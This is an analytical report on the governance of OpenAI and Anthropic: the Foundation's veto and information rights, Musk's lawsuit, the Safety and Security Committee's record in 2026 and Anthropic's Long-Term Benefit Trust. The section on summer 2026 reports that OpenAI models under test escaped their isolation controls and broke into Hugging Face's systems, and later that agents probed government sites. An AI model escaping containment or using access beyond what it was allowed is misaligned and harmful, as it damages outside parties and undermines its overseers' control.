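The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe this power as "sole". Not For Private Gain found the reason in the company's charter, which also lets two-thirds of the shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, which is impossible without Microsoft. That protection will weaken if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake. Even then, the Foundation would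 choose the replacement for any director the shareholders removed.

Clause 7 lists six actions for which the company needs the Foundation's written approval:

1. changing its corporate governance guidelines;
2. changing the article of its charter that states its mission;
3. selling the company or its material assets;
4. issuing more Class N stock;
5. creating other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some uses of Class B stock;
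6. amending its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

Most of these protect the Foundation's existing rights. The list does not include choosing the chief executive, setting the budget, raising money through non-voting shares or signing a contract for computing power. The company's board decides those matters, and if the Foundation disagrees, it has to persuade the directors or replace them. In the old structure, the nonprofit managed the operating company through an entity it owned outright.

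Clause 8 partly meets the objection that critics raised in May. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On every other subject they balance interests like the directors of any PBC. The mission-only rule clearly covers a decision to release a risky model. It apparently does not cover lobbying against a safety law, an omission that Not For Private Gain (2026) criticises. Decisions such as how much computing power to reserve for safety research could fall under either rule, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly how it decides which one applies.

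Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays. Under the memorandum, the rest of the committee's powers come from a resolution that the board passed in September 2024 and that OpenAI has not published.

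The SSC's chair must be a Foundation director and may not sit on the company's board, though the committee's other members may serve on both boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was chair when the restructuring closed. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive, including any further information about safety. In 2022 a director of the nonprofit learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and these rights address that lack of information more directly than any new veto could.

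Clause 13 also helps the Foundation stay informed by requiring the company to give it, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Clause 14 required that within a year one more director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in that role in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The California text refers to a "current" director, and Christiano was new, but Delaware asked only for two directors who are not on the company's board.

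Several clauses require the company to disclose more to the public and the state than Delaware law does. The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, whereas an ordinary PBC reports to its shareholders every two years. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office each quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

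The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period starts only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so one who objects has three weeks to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit.

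Delaware's statement contains almost the same commitments, but only California obtained the promise about the headquarters. California's document is a signed agreement, while in Delaware, Jennings made the commitments a condition of her decision not to object.

### Who can enforce the terms

OpenAI put the terms in several places, which matters when somebody breaks one.

| Term | Where it is written | Who can enforce it |
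|---|---|---|
| Class N rights, the six approvals, the mission-only duty | The company's charter, a public document | The Foundation, and in principle other shareholders where directors breach their duties |
| The SSC's approval right; staff and research for the Foundation | Unpublished contracts between the Foundation and the company | The Foundation |
| Public reports, meetings, 21 days' notice, the second separate director | The California memorandum and the Delaware statement | The attorneys general |
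| The Foundation directors' duty to the mission | Delaware nonprofit law and the Foundation's own charter | The attorneys general and the Foundation's directors |

The first two rows depend on the Foundation being willing to act against a company whose board consists almost entirely of the Foundation's own directors. If the Foundation is unwilling, the attorneys general can step in, because the memorandum repeats the main terms of the charter and the contracts. They also have general powers over charities, which Not For Private Gain reads broadly enough to let them intervene if the Foundation kept a company director who was undermining the mission, or if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

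California would bring a dispute over the memorandum against the Foundation in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The company is not a separate party, although a lawyer at OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation. The memorandum has no expiry date, but the attorney general and the Foundation can end it by written agreement, and no clause requires them to ask a court or the public first. A future attorney general with less interest in AI could therefore agree to end it.

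The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, including the old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

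### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust for turning a charity he had helped fund into a business, and of unjust enrichment for profiting from the change. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) puts the sum at stake at $134 billion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status.

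The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had argued that the three years should start when he later discovered the alleged misconduct. He brought the case in 2024, so the jurors must have thought he knew enough, or should have, by about 2021.

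The jurors did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. They also left undecided both the claim against Microsoft and OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

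Musk's case shows how hard it is for anyone but the attorney general or a charity's own directors to enforce the charity's purpose. Donors normally lose their say once they have made a gift. To get around this, Musk argued that his gifts came with a binding purpose, so the lawyers fought over whether he had attached conditions. The verdict depended on whether he had sued in time, so it did not settle whether a donor in his position can win.

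It also did not test the 2025 deal. The memorandum applies only to the parties who signed it and does not affect lawsuits by anyone else. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, made much the same point the day after the restructuring, saying that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). But few donors could pay for such a lawsuit, and someone harmed by an OpenAI model who had never donated to OpenAI could not have brought Musk's claim. In practice, enforcement depends on two state officials who have many other cases.

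### Did the public lose?

Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's charitable mission, although it was much better than the original plan. The mission used to come before profit in every decision and now does so only on safety and security. The nonprofit has lost its claim to profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, but Microsoft's revised contract includes it.

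Some critics also think the Foundation received too few shares. Transformer cites Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the company. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers assisted the board, which approved the terms unanimously, and that the stake and the warrant together could make the Foundation the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. Almost all of those directors were about to join the company's board, so their unanimity is not strong evidence that the price was fair. The attorneys general's decision not to object is better evidence, since Jennings had her own adviser, but California relied on information from OpenAI, according to its memorandum. Outsiders cannot check the price without the caps and the terms of the warrant, both of which OpenAI could publish.

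OpenAI defends its new structure by saying that the nonprofit still appoints the board and that the structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Foundation's powers are narrower than the nonprofit's were. But when the nonprofit used its broad powers to dismiss Altman in 2023, it could not sustain the decision, partly because it knew too little about the company. The Foundation now has rights to information and a defined veto over releases, and the two attorneys general have specific promises to enforce. A board that wanted to use these powers would be better equipped than the one that dismissed Altman.

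It is much less certain whether this board wants to. *Not For Private Gain* observes that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Founders use special voting shares for the same purpose, and the *Financial Times* described this use in February 2025, when OpenAI wanted protection from Musk.

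## The OpenAI Foundation's first year of oversight

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had four members. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its work went beyond existential risks to "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The other three members also sat on the company's board.

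By December 2026 OpenAI had paused training twice and held back a new model over safety concerns. Its managers could have made these decisions without a foundation overseeing them, so the decisions alone do not show that the Foundation's rights had any effect.

### The two delays

The best evidence that the rights mattered is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more data before its final review also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a September report and calls it encouraging.

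OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, when, for how long, or whether the company changed anything before releasing them. The committee's powers date from a September 2024 board resolution, so one or both requests may have come before the restructuring. The lack of pushback may mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that managers were happy to grant.

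The informal delays may be more informative about the committee than the two formal ones. According to Kolter, the SSC would not finish its review until it had seen the data it wanted. That is a better use of a veto than approving or refusing a release without that data.

### What the SSC knew about the summer 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

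Several groups of employees had seen warning signs by then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorised behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed. The people leading the response did not know the significance of what the first team had seen in May. They fixed the immediate faults, and testing resumed on 7 July.

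Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity three days later. On 20 July its investigators linked the activity to the break-in, and the company disclosed this publicly the next day, about eight weeks after the first warning signs.

OpenAI's account first mentions the SSC at that point. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. No public account shows that anyone told the SSC about the signs in May, the alert in June or the decision to resume testing in July. OpenAI has not said that the committee was unaware of them, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to clarify.

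Kolter's right to see whatever the company's directors saw would have been little use if they did not know either. In 2022 the chief executive had not told a director about ChatGPT's release, but in 2026 the information seems to have stalled much further down the company, between two technical teams. If nobody passes a warning up the company, a committee of part-time directors cannot know to ask for it.

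Better reporting rules would help more than giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) another right. OpenAI says it is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As OpenAI describes them, these rules do not give the SSC a role.

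The incident also shows the limits of a veto over releases, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SSC's approval right extends beyond releases, but the contract behind it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff needed the committee's consent to resume testing.

### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI's rules leave most safety decisions to managers. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions.

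| Decision in 2026 | Reason OpenAI gave | Who explained it | Stated role of the SSC or the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: slow work on the Astra model and pause some training | Possible critical cyber capabilities, and the Hugging Face incident | The company | None |
| September to October: pause training of the most advanced models | Need for more safeguards | The company | None |
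| 28 September: hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None |

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and that its framework therefore required it to slow development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

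KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the September pause was the second in three months. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the same post sets separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. This at least extends OpenAI's written safeguards to the stage where the July incident happened.

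GPT-6.1 Astra was a later version of the model that had caused concern in August. Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

The public record does not show whether management, the company's board or the SSC made any of these three decisions. Management is the most likely decision-maker, because the framework gives it that role and company staff explained the decisions. OpenAI had also been quick to mention the SSC's oversight in July, so it would have had good reason to mention the committee again if the committee had ordered a pause. This is weak evidence, since a private request for more data, of the kind Kolter described, could have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra without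 an announcement.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Beaumont describes the delay as part of a wider industry push to slow development, and notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general was also investigating the company by early September. A company without a foundation might well have delayed under the same pressure.

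Whoever made the decisions in August was working from an incomplete framework. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the critical level, and had left the safeguards for such models unwritten until then. OpenAI had not updated it when it announced that Astra might have reached that level. It was rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Until then the SSC had no written standard for judging the managers' choices on the most dangerous models.

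In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain found that the narrower policy omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, and that it mostly covers models released to outsiders. If that reading is right, the SSC may be the main check on promises that appear only in the older framework.

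### Directors and staff

The Foundation's board has grown from eight members to eleven. In July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Their seats on the company's board are a rare visible use of the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

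On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating advanced AI models for the US government, as the second of its current directors to serve only the Foundation. It also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee now has two members who can follow the company's business without owing it a director's duties. If none of the committee's original four members has left, these two are still outnumbered by three members who sit on both boards.

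*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices and shortly before the memorandum's deadline. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI had to appoint someone by then anyway, and it could have met the requirement with someone who knew much less about AI safety. The second training pause and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision followed within three weeks, but no public information connects Christiano to either.

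Business ties may weaken the board's independence as much as the overlap does. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and Adam D'Angelo hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Several of the people who can halt or slow OpenAI's work could therefore lose money elsewhere if they did so, though this does not show that any director voted badly.

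The committee also seems to have little staff support. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of its employees work on overseeing the company. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A nonprofit can oversee safety without doing the research itself, but it needs people who can check the company's results.

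The Foundation's board has the final say on what help it can reasonably ask of the company, so a shortage of help would mean that the directors had either not asked for more or not insisted on it.

The usefulness of borrowed staff would depend on what expertise the company keeps. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* dates the team's closure to just before the Hugging Face incident, but the OECD's August entry places it afterwards. Reassigning the work may not reduce it, but the committee no longer has a single team to question about it.

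### A fortune in one company's shares

The Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to the *New York Times* report that Slashdot relays. It gave away about $41 million that year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. Not For Private Gain considers this slow and notes that private foundations must spend 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule does not apply to the Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation.

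The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, which gives its directors a reason not to delay releases. A 1% fall in the price would cost the Foundation more than the total grants it approved in those eight months.

The same holding gives the Foundation a strong reason to prevent an accident that would ruin OpenAI, but no extra reason to prevent harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the share price. The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock, though it would have fewer votes to oppose other shareholders if they tried to remove one.

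### How the critics grade the first year

Two campaigns on the issue, Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card*, have published assessments of OpenAI's compliance with the 2025 terms. Not For Private Gain fought the original restructuring plan. *OpenAI Report Card* comes from a group that had written to California's attorney general in May to say that the board structure did not protect independent oversight.

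Even so, Not For Private Gain found no clear breach. Of the 20 commitments it checked in September, it rated five as met and eight as presumably met. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the provision of staff and resources, and the independence of the company's board. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those. Its factual claims are more reliable than its suspicions about motives, because much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications and sworn testimony.

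*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also wrongly states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The memorandum requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs.

In its account of the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that the break-in should never have happened and that early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also says that the training pause in August significantly set back its research. The account includes much less about oversight. The Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI", but neither organisation has published a list of the committee's decisions.

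There is no official account yet of how the SSC used its powers, what staff it had or when it learned of the incident. The company's first annual report on its mission would be the obvious place for one. Not For Private Gain expected that report around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. It had not appeared by September, and it was not among the latest items in OpenAI's newsroom in early November.

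### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's Class N rights when OpenAI lists, so they should survive unless the Foundation's board gives them up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this.

The SSC's approval right is less secure, because it comes from a private contract between the Foundation and the company. The two could presumably agree to change it, and the same people make up most of both boards. The memorandum's 21-day notice rule does not mention that contract, so the attorneys general might learn of a change only afterwards. They could still object, because weakening the right would conflict with the memorandum's terms.

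New shares will also dilute the Foundation's votes. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. If each share has one vote, other shareholders would then need about 86% of the shares the Foundation does not own to remove a director against its wishes, down from 90% at closing. Shares sold in a listing would lower that figure further.

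A listing would also let shareholders with much smaller stakes sue over the directors' balancing duty. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake required would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million, which a campaign group or a single wealthy critic could afford.

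## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave the power to elect most of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees gain nothing when the company's value rises. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has nearly all its wealth in the company it controls. Contracts from Anthropic's 2021 fundraising already provided for an early version of the Trust, then called a committee. Anthropic and its outside advisers reworked the design over the next two years. The company announced the result in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

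Anthropic presented the Trust as a response to externalities. Because the company was a public benefit corporation, its directors could already weigh harm to the public, but they answered only to shareholders and so had little incentive to do it. The founders therefore created the Trust as a shareholder that would give directors this incentive.

### What the trustees can do

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with seats for five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. All three were outside lawyers who helped to design the Trust.

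The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors but has almost no economic value. Morley and colleagues describe a five-person board to which the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three. Investors who bought shares in 2023 or later would elect one director.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its charter, set the timing. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained a copy from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The Trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money fast enough to bring the date forward to November 2024.

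The Trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees' job is broader than protecting safety. They must make sure that Anthropic balances its investors' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or when the cost would clearly outweigh the benefit. In its safety policy, Anthropic also promised to share the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities with the trustees and to have a designated employee report to them every quarter.

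Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous author's reading of the September 2026 certificate, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares among these actions. The 2024 certificate entitled the trustees to five days' notice before shares with half the voting power changed hands. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before a change of control.

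The Trust's right to notice does not give it a veto. On loops's reading of the certificate, the trustees would have to block decisions through the directors they elect, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure its leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

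If a trustee learned that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, she would have to convince her fellow trustees, and together they would have to persuade the board or replace enough directors to win a vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee need only withhold its approval. Anthropic's arrangement is better suited to decisions that can be made more slowly, such as whether the chief executive takes safety seriously enough to keep the job.

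### Empty seats

Anthropic had planned for the Trust's predecessor to elect its first director in 2023. The trustees elected Jay Kreps, the head of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy left the board at about the same time, so the board still had only four members.

| Date | Seats the trustees could fill | Directors they had elected |
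|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| January 2026 | A majority | Kreps and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and probably Chris Liddell |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Narasimhan and probably Liddell |

Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026. Anthropic then announced that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board", in a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. The company kept its 2023 promise that this would happen within four years, but by then the trustees had been entitled to elect a majority for about 17 months.

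It is not certain whom Anthropic counted as the fourth Trust-appointed director. Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it appointed Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, in February 2026. Kingston came to think that the fourth director was more likely Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. If so, the trustees' majority depended on one of the managers they were supposed to oversee. However, loops matched the seats in the later certificate to the directors and found that only Liddell could fill the remaining Trust seat.

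The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May and left three directors elected by the Trust and three by other shareholders. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the two groups had disagreed that summer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, would have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented this by filling Kreps's seat, but it was still empty in early October.

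Neither the trustees nor Anthropic has given a public reason for the delays. Capable directors with no competing business are hard to find, and loops presumes Kreps left over a conflict of interest. The trustees may also have felt no urgency because they trusted the managers, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

The Trust has had trouble filling its seats too. The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, still the chair; Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Trust has apparently not had five trustees since Matheny left.

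In January 2026 Bahl and Robinson left, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined (Anthropic (2026)). Cuéllar resigned in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. By September the trustees were Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A fourth trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October (Kahn (2026)).

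Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rules on independence. Trustees may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a job there has a financial reason to please its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A waiting period before trustees could take jobs at the company would remove the doubt with few drawbacks.

Matheny and Christiano were also the two founding trustees who knew most about AI safety. Their successors know more about law, security and economics, and Kingston worries that the Trust lacks expertise on how people might lose control of an AI system. He adds that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Endorsing the book takes less technical knowledge than judging whether a particular model is safe, so the trustees probably depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside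 advisers for technical judgments.

### The shareholders' override

From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this kind of supermajority termination right a "kill switch". Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, but it did not publish the figures.

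The designers argued for an override because nobody had tried such a trust before. Anthropic wrote that it was rare to get something like this right first time, and that it wanted to test the Trust before recommending it to others. Most changes would still need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. The override was for cases in which the trustees refused. Without it, trustees who choose their own successors could damage the company for years and nobody could remove them. The threshold for using it would rise because Anthropic would need fewer corrections as it gained experience, while its technology would become more dangerous.

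In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that the shareholders' override could cancel the rest of the arrangement. Outsiders did not know how large a majority it required or who held the votes. Shareholders might never need to use the override, because trustees who knew that they could use it would avoid upsetting them. He also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence, because publishing the percentages would have almost no downside for the company and he could think of little reason to hide them unless they were embarrassing.

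The point about threats is strong, and it applies to any guardian whom others can dismiss. The inference from silence is weaker, because private companies seldom publish agreements with their shareholders. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets the Trust's rules, or at least let an independent person read it and report on it. He did not claim that the trustees should have as much power as possible.

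He found part of the answer in the certificate, which he obtained soon afterwards. It defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for shareholder votes on changing the Trust's rights, and this threshold would change a year after the final phase-in date. Three-quarters of the board also had to approve any change to the certificate's rules on the Trust, which meant four directors on a full board of five. Once the trustees had elected three of the five, such a change therefore needed the approval of at least two of those three.

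The trustees weakened this protection by being slow to elect directors. In late 2024 the Trust had elected only one of the board's four members. The other three made up exactly 75% of the board, so if the rule counted only sitting directors, they could have approved a change without the fourth, though the shareholders would also have had to approve it.

A press report that relied on unnamed sources put the threshold at 85% of the voting power. Even if that figure is right, its effect depends on who has votes. Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority. If 30% of all shares carried no votes, an 85% threshold would require the holders of 59.5% of all shares to agree, and the holders of slightly more than 10.5% could block the change.

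If the founders held more than 15% of the votes, investors could have used the override to remove the Trust only with some founders' support. The trustees would then have had a reason to stay on good terms with the founders, who run the company. Stein-Perlman later tried to work out who held which shares but found too little public information, though he tentatively came to regard the threshold as reasonable.

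By September 2026 the certificate had changed. On loops's reading, it no longer let other shareholders override the Trust, and it let Class T stock become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. Any remaining override must therefore be in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The certificate also refers to a voting agreement that the Trust has apparently signed. That agreement was not public either, and loops points out that it might require the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way.

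Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, confirms that Class T stock generally elects and removes a majority of directors and has no economic rights. This rules out the worst possibility, that the trustees' votes had been announced but never legally established. It is still unclear how easily shareholders could have taken those votes away before the listing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the share classes created for the listing allow the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

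### Influence on two decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause work on more powerful models, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards were not ready. The Trust existed to deal with extreme risks, so its trustees had good reason to take an interest. No public account shows what they advised or whether they objected.

The trustees may well have agreed with the change. Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, and a pause by one company might let less careful rivals overtake it. Cuéllar, who was a trustee at the time, took a senior job at Anthropic six months later, which would be less likely if he had seriously disagreed with the company. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

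If the trustees did object, they lacked the votes to stop it. By February the Trust had elected at most three of the six directors, so its directors could at best have tied the vote. The chief executive would have broken the tie if the rule in the September certificate already applied. The trustees could have avoided this by electing another director at any time in the previous year.

There is slightly more evidence on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic made available only to selected organisations in 2026. According to one account, the trustees encouraged the limited release. This is plausible, because Kahn writes that trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. But no published record of their advice confirms it, and Anthropic's managers had their own reasons for caution, since criminals could have used the model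 to attack the company's customers. Better evidence of the Trust's power would be a case in which the trustees or their directors stopped managers from releasing a model, but no such case is public.

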